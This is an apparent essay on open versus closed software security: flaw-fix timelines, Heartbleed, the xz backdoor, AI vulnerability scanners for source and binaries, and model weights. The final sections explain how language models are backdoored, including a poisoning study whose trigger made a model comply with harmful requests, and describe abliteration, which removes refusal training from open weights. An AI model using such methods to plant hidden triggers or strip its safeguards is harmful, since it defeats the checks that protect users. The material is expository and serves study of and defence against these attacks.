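Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how long fixes take instead. Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software and gives every maker the same 90-day deadline before publishing them. Schoen (2022) analysed the 376 flaws the team had reported from 2019 to 2021. Linux developers took an average of 25 days to fix a flaw, Google 44, Mozilla 46, Apple 69, Microsoft 83 and Oracle 109, though Oracle had only seven flaws in the sample.

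Release schedules seem to explain much of open source's good showing in the ranking. Apple's closed iPhone system took 70 days and two versions of the largely open Android took 72. Schoen suspects that Microsoft was slow because it ships security updates once a month.

For browsers, the time taken to fix a flaw can also be measured separately from the time users wait to get the fix. WebKit, the open-source engine in Apple's Safari, had a public fix after an average of 12 days, but users waited another 61 days for the update. During those two months, an attacker could read the fix and work out the flaw. Google's Chrome shortened the wait to 25 days, and Firefox's developers delayed publishing security patches to reduce the exposure.

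Schoen cautions that the samples are small and that individual researchers chose what to study. Companies may also work faster when Project Zero is about to publish. Microsoft's 80 flaws and Linux's 25 are still a better basis for comparison than a CVE count, because the same team reported them all under the same rules.

A quick repair helps only after somebody finds the flaw. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues studied 11 open-source projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022) and found that flaws stayed in the code for about four years on average. The average was about two years for Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and about seven for OpenSSL, an encryption library, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*. The average age of fixed flaws was rising as the code got older. Fuzzers, which test programs automatically by feeding them masses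 of odd input, had not significantly shortened the lives of memory flaws. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) likewise found that flaws in open-source packages were lasting longer, despite the packages' large communities. Outsiders cannot do the same study on a closed vendor's products, because it requires the history of every change to the code.

The nearest thing to a direct comparison comes from people who kept flaws secret in order to use them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), published by the RAND Corporation, uses data from a group of exploit developers on more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. Ablon's slides list 123 flaws in closed software, 74 in open software and 10 that were mixed or fitted neither group.

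Exploits and the flaws they used lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that predicted a long or short life, including whether the code was open. They had usable lifetimes for only 127 exploits, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and they recommended comparing open and closed code more closely. But if open software's many reviewers had been removing flaws much faster than vendors removed them from closed software, even a sample of this size should have shown it.

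They also estimated that other people find and disclose only 5.7% of the zero-days in a stockpile within a year. CyberScoop reports that the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. These numbers are consistent with Anderson's example, in which a defender rarely finds the flaw that an attacker holds. The estimates don't count people who found the same flaw and kept quiet.

Evidence from actual attacks is mixed. *A Quantitative Study of Security Bug Fixes of GitHub Repositories* (2020) describes a comparison by Sam Ransbotham in which attackers targeted open-source software more often than closed. Yet Microsoft has more entries than any other company in the American government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Attackers target widely used software, so neither fact shows which code is easier to break into.

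### Heartbleed and the many eyes

The programmer Eric Raymond coined the best-known slogan of open source: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Elias Levy, who moderated the security mailing list Bugtraq, gave the usual reply, which Schryen quotes: "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?"

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public on 7 April 2014, seems to support Levy's view. Web servers use OpenSSL to encrypt their traffic. It lets a computer check that a connection is still alive by sending a short message, along with the message's length, and getting the same message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key. Around half a million supposedly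 secure websites were vulnerable.

The missing check was about as simple as the one in the photo viewer. A second developer had reviewed the code before it was added, and the flaw then remained in released versions for two years, although anyone could read the code. OpenSSL had one full-time employee and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although much of the internet's commerce relied on it. Large technology companies began paying for its upkeep after the disclosure.

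Raymond's slogan applies only when there are enough eyeballs, and OpenSSL did not have enough. When skilled people did look, they found the flaw quickly. A Google researcher and a Finnish security company discovered it independently at about the same time. That would be very unlikely if testers found flaws at random, as Anderson's model assumes, so it suggests that researchers tend to look in the same places at the same time. Schryen mentions a study of the operating system OpenBSD that also found such overlaps. If rediscovery is common in code that has just attracted researchers' interest, then reporting and fixing flaws there does more good than the RAND average implies.

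Two years was also short for OpenSSL, where about seven was typical, and closed encryption code was not safe either. Windows servers used Microsoft's own library and escaped Heartbleed, but in November 2014 Microsoft had to patch a flaw in that library that could let an attacker run commands on the machine, which is worse than leaking memory as Heartbleed did.

### The xz backdoor

The second test involved deliberate sabotage. xz is a set of tools for compressing files that comes with almost every version of Linux. For years, one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful patches. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan gradually gained his trust and permission to publish new versions.

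In February and March 2024 Jia Tan released two versions of xz that contained a backdoor. On some systems the program that accepts remote logins loads part of xz, and the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands there without a valid login. Jia Tan had disguised most of the code as test files. The script that unpacked it was in the release package but not in the public repository, where people normally read the source.

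Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring its speed on a test version of Debian when he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first backdoored release. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the stable ones that most servers run.

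Nobody caught the backdoor by reading the source, so the many eyes failed in the literal sense. Freund found it through the program's behaviour, which he could also have noticed in a closed product. Because the software was open, he could trace a half-second delay into somebody else's component and explain it in public without asking a company's permission. Within hours other people were analysing the code and Linux distributors were withdrawing the bad versions. It was still very lucky that someone persistent enough to investigate a half-second delay was running the test version.

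Openness also gave Jia Tan a way in, because a stranger could earn control of the project by doing good work. But closed companies have had intruders too. Juniper's engineers missed the change to their firewall software for about three years. In 2020 hackers put a backdoor into updates of Orion, a network management product from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor roughly nine months later, while investigating a break-in to its own systems.

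The SolarWinds hackers inserted their code while the company's computers were building the product, so reading the stored source would not have revealed it. Reading the xz repository would also have missed the script that activated the xz backdoor, because the script was only in the release package. Anybody could have found the script by comparing the package with the public repository, but nobody did, partly because release packages routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks. SolarWinds' customers had no way to make such a comparison.

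## AI tools that find flaws, and what they change for closed code

In the comparisons of open and closed software, people did nearly all the searching for flaws. Skilled reviewers were scarce, so much open code went unread, and taking a binary apart was slow enough to give closed programs some protection. During 2025 and 2026, language models became good at both reading source code and taking binaries apart. They might supply the reviewers that OpenSSL lacked, but they might also remove the protection closed code had.

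### How a model searches source code

Fuzzers look for crashes, and older code scanners look for patterns that have caused flaws before. A language model works more like a human reviewer. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a commercial scanner that reads the source, follows data from file to file and works out how the parts of a program fit together. In the photo viewer, a model could identify that the caption's length comes from the picture file, follow the caption to where the program copies it, and find that the program doesn't compare the length with 200 first.

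*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such a search. The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report if the test confirmed it. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw. The model had first rated the files from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to contain something interesting, and the copies started with the highest-rated files. Another copy then read the reports and threw out those describing real but trivial flaws.

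The testing step matters because language models make mistakes that sound confident. For memory errors, such as the missing length check, a standard tool can detect when the program accesses memory it shouldn't, so false reports rarely get past testing. A person has to judge a report that a login page admits someone it should refuse, because the program does nothing visibly wrong for such a tool to detect.

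### What Mythos Preview found in open code

The model in these tests was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through Project Glasswing, and also ran it on open-source code.

The oldest flaw it found was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known mainly for its security. The code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived contained two mistakes. One was harmless alone and the other seemed impossible to reach, but together they let a remote attacker crash the machine. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

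Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed heavily and written papers on how to fuzz. This flaw and the one in OpenBSD lasted far longer than the four-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, although many people had examined the code. The model was therefore finding flaws that careful readers had missed, as well as flaws in code nobody had looked at.

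By 22 May the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two severity grades. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts a flaw as real even if the report is a duplicate or the maintainers decide not to fix it, so the 90.6% figure doesn't show how useful the reports were to the people who received them.

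### The shortage of people to fix flaws

By the same date, Anthropic had sent maintainers 530 reports of serious flaws, and 75 of the flaws had patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes totals of 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches across all severities.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allows for a repair, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the maintainers were overloaded. They were already receiving many poor reports that other people had written with AI. Several told Anthropic they had no capacity left, and some asked it to send its findings more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

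By November the 90 days had long run out for the reports sent in spring, so the first reason no longer explained much. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, gives later counts from Anthropic's public ledger. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. Since 8 September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

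VulnCheck calls this a staggering failure, which is too harsh because the 37,966 seem to be what Anthropic's dashboard calls candidates, meaning every crash or suspicion the model produced before anybody checked it. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's scanning of open code had found 5,500 verified flaws by October, which is a fairer number to compare the fixes with. On that basis, about 4% had a recorded fix. The ledger also misses some repairs. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number marked fixed. More than 1,600 findings had become duplicates since September, and VulnCheck thinks other people found and fixed many of these flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. Even if the true number of fixes is several times 217, most of the verified flaws are probably still unfixed.

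Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but was troubled that almost none had a patch, and objected that Anthropic released few details and asked to be trusted. Schneier had earlier set two conditions for open code, competent inspection and prompt repair. Models have made the first much easier to meet, but the second still depends on a maintainer with time to read the report, check whether it is right, and make a change that doesn't break anything.

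In October Anthropic began offering a scanning service to open-source projects that ask for it, which leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a tool that transfers data over networks, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. That record is much worse than 90.6%, but no security firm had filtered the reports first, and the maintainers were judging whether each report described a vulnerability that mattered to curl.

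Companies with paid staff have coped better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, so being open source doesn't prevent fixes when somebody pays for the work. Business customers of Anthropic's scanner used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed to these companies fixing their own code. According to CNA, the Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

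The best new argument for closed code is that a vendor can run a strong AI model over its own source, fix the flaws it finds and ship the repairs before any outsider has read the code. An unpaid volunteer who maintains open-source software may get the same list of flaws from a stranger and have only one free evening a week to fix them. But the argument only works for vendors that scan and fix their code, and customers can't check whether they do.

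### How a model reads a binary

A compiler discards the parts of source code that only people need, such as comments, variable names and the programmer's own ways of grouping data. It may also merge functions or rearrange loops to make the program faster. The program's behaviour stays the same, including its mistakes. If nothing in the photo viewer's source checks the caption's length, no instruction in the binary checks it either.

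A decompiler turns the instructions that a disassembler recovers into code that resembles C source code, usually with placeholder names such as "v7" where the programmer wrote "caption". Researchers have long worked from this awkward code. A language model can now rewrite it with sensible names and a clearer structure, then search the result for flaws.

The rewriting is guesswork. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested methods of this kind on 45,000 samples. The methods did worse on binaries that the compiler had optimised aggressively, and much worse on programs written in languages other than C. Kohli and colleagues also warn that a model may write code that reads well but behaves differently from the original, which is a serious problem for someone looking for small mistakes.

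Rebuilding source code from a binary and then quickly checking it for flaws doesn't work very well. In *VulDec*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) trained one model to rebuild the code and another to label each rebuilt function as vulnerable or safe. On a realistic test, in which 3% of the functions were vulnerable, the labels scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights vulnerable and safe functions equally as groups. Labelling every function safe would have scored about 0.49.

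Carlini and colleagues got around the problem by giving Mythos Preview both the reconstructed source and the original binary, and telling it to check its ideas against the binary. They otherwise ran the search as they had for open code. The model found flaws in closed browsers and operating systems, including some that could take down servers remotely. As of April, the makers hadn't fixed any of these flaws, so Anthropic published only digital fingerprints of the reports, which will let outsiders confirm later that it had the reports at the time.

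### DeepBinary and SLYP

Windows is a good place to measure this skill because Microsoft distributes the binaries publicly but keeps the source code private. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on twelve parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. In each run of the test, called DeepBinary, a model got one binary, a decompiler and a debugger, and worked on isolated virtual machines (simulated computers) with no hint of where to look. It had to support every claim with a small program that crashed Windows. The researchers' system reran each program on fresh machines, and a language model then judged whether the explanation fitted the crash and whether two reports described the same flaw.

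The researchers made 204 runs, which took 4,119 hours and cost $53,500 in model fees. The models found flaws in all twelve targets. To learn which were still unknown or unfixed, the researchers tried the crash programs on a version of Windows from September 2026, nine months newer than the one the models had studied. They counted 146 distinct flaws that still crashed it, or about $366 per zero-day, excluding the cost of the virtual machines and the judging. Of the 146, 82 can only crash the computer and 43 can leak information. The other 21 are more dangerous because they could let an attacker run code or gain control.

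OpenAI gave a grant for the work, and its model GPT-6 Sol did best. In the main experiment, Sol found 116 distinct flaws at a cost of $37 each, including some that Microsoft has since fixed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 56, and three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. At most 11% of the findings could have come from a fix the model had seen in training.

Between January and September Microsoft fixed 228 flaws that had been present in the version studied, and the main experiment had found only 58 of them. Only 16 of the 70 zero-days in the main experiment turned up in more than one model's results. Many flaws evidently remain, as in Anderson's example of a million rare flaws, and a defender who scans a program once can't assume that an attacker's scan will find the same ones.

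The results differ for the more serious flaws. The models reported 64 that could let an attacker run code or gain control, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. Microsoft had fixed 48 of these by September. In the RAND data, other people found and disclosed only about 6% of a stockpile of flaws in a year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the RAND flaws had been chosen by people who wanted to keep them, but the gap is large enough to suggest that independent searchers now find the same serious flaws much more often. Microsoft released three quarters of its 228 fixes from July to September, which would fit a surge in AI-assisted searching inside and outside the company.

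The same laboratory at the University of Illinois had earlier studied Windows background services, which run with more privileges than the programs that call them. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, built an agent program called SLYP that helps a model navigate a binary. They tested it on 379 functions, 64 of which had one kind of timing flaw. SLYP found all 64. With only basic tools for reading binaries, OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49. The best traditional analyser found at most 35 and raised 216 false alarms, compared with two to four for SLYP.

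The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the list of 64 flaws included only those that the AI agents had found and a few that other researchers had reported. A flaw that everybody missed could not count against SLYP. Each agent also had three attempts at every service, and the researchers kept the best one. The comparison with the traditional analyser is more convincing, and so is the $203,000 that Microsoft paid in rewards for the project's reports. By then, SLYP had found 39 zero-days, 23 of which had received CVEs.

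### What secrecy still costs an attacker

DeepBinary included two experiments that help measure how much obscurity protects closed code. In the first, the researchers removed the debugging symbols, which are the names of functions and data that a company may publish alongside a binary, as Microsoft does for Windows. Sol found 44 flaws without the symbols, compared with an average of 70 with them. That is 37% fewer, but it comes from one run over the twelve targets, and the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 54%. All of the loss came from the parts of Windows that handle files and disks. Sol found about as many flaws as before on the other targets.

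If flaws turn up at a steady rate, an attacker without symbols must search about 1.6 times as much to find the same number. Sol's cost per flaw would rise from $37 to about $60. Withholding symbols gives a company some protection, but very little against an attacker with a few thousand dollars.

In the second experiment, the researchers took away the decompiler and its related tools, leaving a debugger that can show raw instructions. Sol found 23 flaws, 67% fewer, and half of its runs found nothing. This effect is larger, but a company cannot impose it on an attacker, because Ghidra, the decompiler Sol normally used, is free to download. The most a company can do is scramble its code before shipping it, so that such tools work badly. The 67% is therefore a rough guess at what very good scrambling could achieve, and an attacker would still find a third of the flaws. Sol found about a fifth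 more flaws with expensive commercial decompilers than with Ghidra, although that difference might be chance.

Neither Kim's team nor Lee's compared a binary with its source. Anderson put the advantage of having the source at three to five times for human testers. The DeepBinary figure of 1.6 covers only the gain from adding names to a bare binary, and going from there to full source code might bring a larger gain. A direct test would be to compile an open-source program and give the same model the same budget on the source and on the binary.

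The published costs allow only a crude comparison, because the models and targets differed and Carlini's team and Kim's defined a finding differently. If "several dozen" findings in OpenBSD means about 40, they cost at most $500 each with the source available. The DeepBinary zero-days cost $366 each without it. These figures show that a lack of source no longer puts a closed program out of an attacker's reach, but not that source code is worthless to an attacker.

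### Quiet repairs

To find a closed vendor's silent repairs, outsiders have to compare old and new binaries. Kim and colleagues automated most of that work. Their system matched the functions in each Windows update with those in the previous version, and a language model picked out the changes that looked like security repairs. Another agent worked out what each repair had fixed. The researchers reviewed by hand each of the 228 fixes found this way.

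They needed the list to find out when each repair had become public. An attacker could use such a list to attack people who haven't installed the update. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known flaws in Linux from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 that looked usable and wrote a working attack for more than half of them. Each attack used to take a skilled person days or weeks. This puts more pressure on open projects, whose patches are public as soon as somebody writes them. WebKit's users wait two months for updates, and would now be exposed for most of that time to anybody with a good model. But users of closed software have also lost much of the protection they got from unreadable patches.

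### The Claude Code leak

Two companies faced these questions in the spring of 2026, one when its closed code became public and the other when it closed its open code. On 31 March Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its agent program for programmers. Claude Code lets a model read files and run commands on the user's computer, within permission rules the user can set. Copies spread across the internet despite the company's takedown notices. Within days a security firm reported a serious flaw that let attackers skip the permission checks.

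Someone could probably have found the flaw without the leak. Claude Code runs on its users' machines, so every user already had the complete program, compressed by removing comments and shortening names. The leak added the original names, roughly what symbols provide to someone studying Windows, and the programmers' comments. Anyone could also have tested the permission checks without reading code, by setting a rule and seeing whether the program obeyed it. In August 2025, months before the leak, the security firm Cymulate reported two other flaws in Claude Code's restrictions after taking apart the version Anthropic ships.

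The timing still suggests that the leak sped up the discovery of the flaw. Readable code is quicker to search, and the news drew many curious people to it in the same week. One case is not enough to separate these two effects, but either would fit the temporary rise in exposure that Hoepman and Jacobs expected from publication. The flaw had been on users' computers before 31 March, and an attacker who found it earlier would have had no reason to report it.

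### Cal.com closes its code

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, developed it in the open for about five years before moving its main product to a private repository in April 2026. The company argued that attackers can now use AI to search open code systematically for flaws, so publishing the code was like handing out the plans of a bank vault. It left a separate version open for hobbyists.

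Sam Saffron, a founder of the open-source forum software Discourse, replied that it would stay open. Saffron argued that defenders can run the same AI scanners on their own code, and that an open project also benefits when other people scan it. A web application already sends much of its code to every visitor's browser, and attackers can probe the rest by sending it requests.

These replies are good, but they don't mention that closing the code of a hosted service hides considerably more than closing the code of a program that people install. Attackers can get Windows as a binary. The main part of Cal.com runs on the company's own servers, so an attacker who can't get the source can't get a binary either, and has only black-box access. DeepBinary doesn't measure how well a model does with only that access.

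Closing the code also has drawbacks for Cal.com. Earlier versions remain public and will be useful to attackers until the company has rewritten the parts that matter. Outsiders can no longer scan the new code and report flaws, and Anthropic's scanning of open-source projects won't cover it, so the company's own staff will have to do all of the searching. Cal.com may end up safer than before if they run good models over every change, but relying on the private repository instead would make secrecy the main protection, which Kerckhoffs' principle warns against.

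Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws in open code that defenders found first using AI. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it traced to Anthropic. That may be because defenders tell maintainers first, so it's weak evidence about what an attacker with an equally good model would do.

### Who may use the strongest models

Saffron's point that defenders can run the same scanners holds only if they have access to them. Anthropic chose the first 50 or so members of Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, on conditions set by the company. In August Anthropic let business customers scan their code with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, but they receive only the results, not direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Anthropic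 also set aside $35 million to help secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

Since 6 October Anthropic has run a programme with three levels of access. CNA reports that open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, can apply for the first, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Only organisations can apply for the second, which adds authorised test attacks. The third, which has the fewest restrictions, is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank payments. Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

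Anthropic imposed the restrictions because a model that finds flaws for defenders will find them for attackers too. In May it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. That is a fair reason for caution, and an unrestricted release in April would have reached criminals when maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. But the restrictions let a private company, sometimes together with one government, decide whose software gets the best inspection first. A volunteer in a country that Washington distrusts may have to wait longer than a bank. Independent researchers who want to examine a proprietary product can't apply for the second level, however good their record.

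Open-weight models weaken this control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 19 flaws in the main DeepBinary experiment for $208 in total, about $11 each, and 13 of them still worked against the September version of Windows. That is far fewer than Sol's 116, but anybody can download DeepSeek's weights and run the model without applying to its maker, whether they want to repair Windows or attack it.

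## How trained models differ from ordinary software

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can run, copy and change it, and in that respect publishing weights is like publishing source code. But nobody can read the weights and tell what the model will do.

Compiled software and model weights are both hard to read, but each instruction in a binary has one exact meaning, and a decompiler can produce something like the source code because a person once wrote it. A model's weights instead come from a training program, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model gets better at predicting its training text. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion weights, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. No single weight holds a rule such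 as "refuse to help with weapons". Researchers can identify some patterns inside a model that match recognisable ideas, but they can't yet explain most of its behaviour. In practice, as Hall and colleagues observe, people often have to judge such systems by their inputs and outputs. That method covers only the inputs testers thought to try.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A model has a backdoor if it behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, even for an inspector who holds the weights. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on past applications, but the company can sell applicants a tiny change to their paperwork,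 perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that can be added to any model using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that looks for a valid signature hidden in the small details of each input and overrides the model's answer if it finds one. Someone without the key could query the model for years without finding an input on which it differs from the honest version, because that would require forging a signature. Even seeing some of the inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones. The guarantee applies only to people who can query the model but not see inside it, and a person who examined the weights might notice the extra component.

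The other construction withstands that examination, but it applies to much simpler models. One, called random Fourier features, takes a loan application as a list of numbers *x* and calculates cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)) for many pairs of a random list *g* and a random offset *b*. Training sets only the weight of each cosine, and the sign of the weighted total decides the loan.

A dishonest trainer chooses a secret list *s* and picks each *g* so that *g*·*s* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an application then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Anyone who doesn't know *s* would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem to tell the rigged lists from ordinary random ones, and cryptographers have good reason to think that is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved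 that the inspector cannot detect the rigging even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

The proof therefore depends on an unproven but credible assumption that certain problems are hard to solve, and it covers small, older types of model, not language models like Claude or Kimi. It also addresses only detection. A user may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by adding random noise to each input, though this method works only if the user knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are. Still, the result rules out any general guarantee that experts who have the weights will find whatever is hidden in them.

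Many attackers don't control a model's training and can only slip bad examples into the training data, which is called poisoning. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that if the secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on those examples, nobody can hide the rule the way a cryptographer hides a key.

If training on a certain number of examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would therefore also be too hard to plant. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and never produced a backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not learn.

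But the defender needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko says that having the weights doesn't provide them, and a defender who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have any.

### How few documents it takes

Companies collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can post. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly constant as the training set grows.

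Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and included poisoned documents in the training text. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase but otherwise write normally. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

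The researchers also tested a more worrying trigger than one that produces gibberish. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they were followed by the trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the amount of clean data.

Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has over 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and an attacker can't be sure that a company will collect the documents. Poisoning still looks like less work than planting the xz backdoor, since the attacker only has to publish some web pages and wait.

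### What training data and code would add

A poisoned model's training data contains the poisoned documents, but its weights don't. If users noticed a model producing nonsense after an odd phrase, outsiders with the data could search for the phrase, find the 250 documents and perhaps trace who posted them. They would also have the trigger examples that Kaneko's defender needs. Without such a clue, finding the poison would be much harder, because fewer than two word fragments in every million would be poisoned.

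Published training code lets researchers rerun part of a model's training and change one thing at a time. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the training code and copies of the models saved at many stages of training. They resumed training one model from its halfway point, added poisoned data and tracked when the model learned the backdoor. They couldn't have done this with only the final weights.

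Even publishing everything wouldn't expose the loan company's rigged random numbers, because the company runs the agreed program on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that someone else supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together. The trainer would then prove it used them, which takes far more computing than the training. Only other large AI companies could afford to repeat the training of the largest models and compare results.

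### Copies nobody can recall

When the maker of a photo viewer publishes a security patch, users have a reason to install it, because the flaw puts them at risk. A model that gives detailed help with a cyberattack puts other people at risk, and a user who wants that help can keep the old file when the developer releases a safer version. A company that runs its model on its own servers can quickly replace it for everyone, and can also watch for misuse and close accounts.

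Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues showed how to do this with little computation and no retraining. They ran a model on harmful and harmless requests and averaged its internal activations for each set. The difference between the two averages was one pattern that seemed to control refusal. They then edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce this pattern, and it mostly stopped refusing while its other abilities barely changed. The method worked on 13 open models.

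People now call this "abliteration". In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" and "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Many are probably variants of the same few originals. Hugging Face removed one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but removing a model from the site doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

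Some models have few effective safeguards to remove. When American and British government testers asked Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to write attack code, its safeguards did not stop it from trying, according to NIST. Kimi K3 was much less capable than the best American models. In an attack on a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest of those models.

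### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered material related to biological weapons. The models did poorly on questions about the subject, with no visible loss elsewhere. They still did poorly after 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few dozen. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user pasted into the conversation.

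Moonshot AI tried something similar with hacking, at a much larger scale. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. For that extra training, the company removed hacking material from the text and the trial-and-error practice tasks, but kept general programming. It also trained a version without these cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and Kimi K3 33.3%.

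The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but it removed only about a sixth of the gain from the extra training. That makes sense, since a model that understands programs well enough to repair them has most of what it needs to break them. Biology may be easier to filter because the dangerous facts are further from everyday knowledge. The two experiments also differ in that O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data, while K3.1 Pro inherited what K3 had already learned.

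*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, in The Indian Express, reports that Moonshot did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It seems to have succeeded. On ExploitGym, a test of attack skills, the released model scored 20.7 and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4, according to Moonshot's figures in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports a smaller gap on one important benchmark, where the model is only a few points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5.

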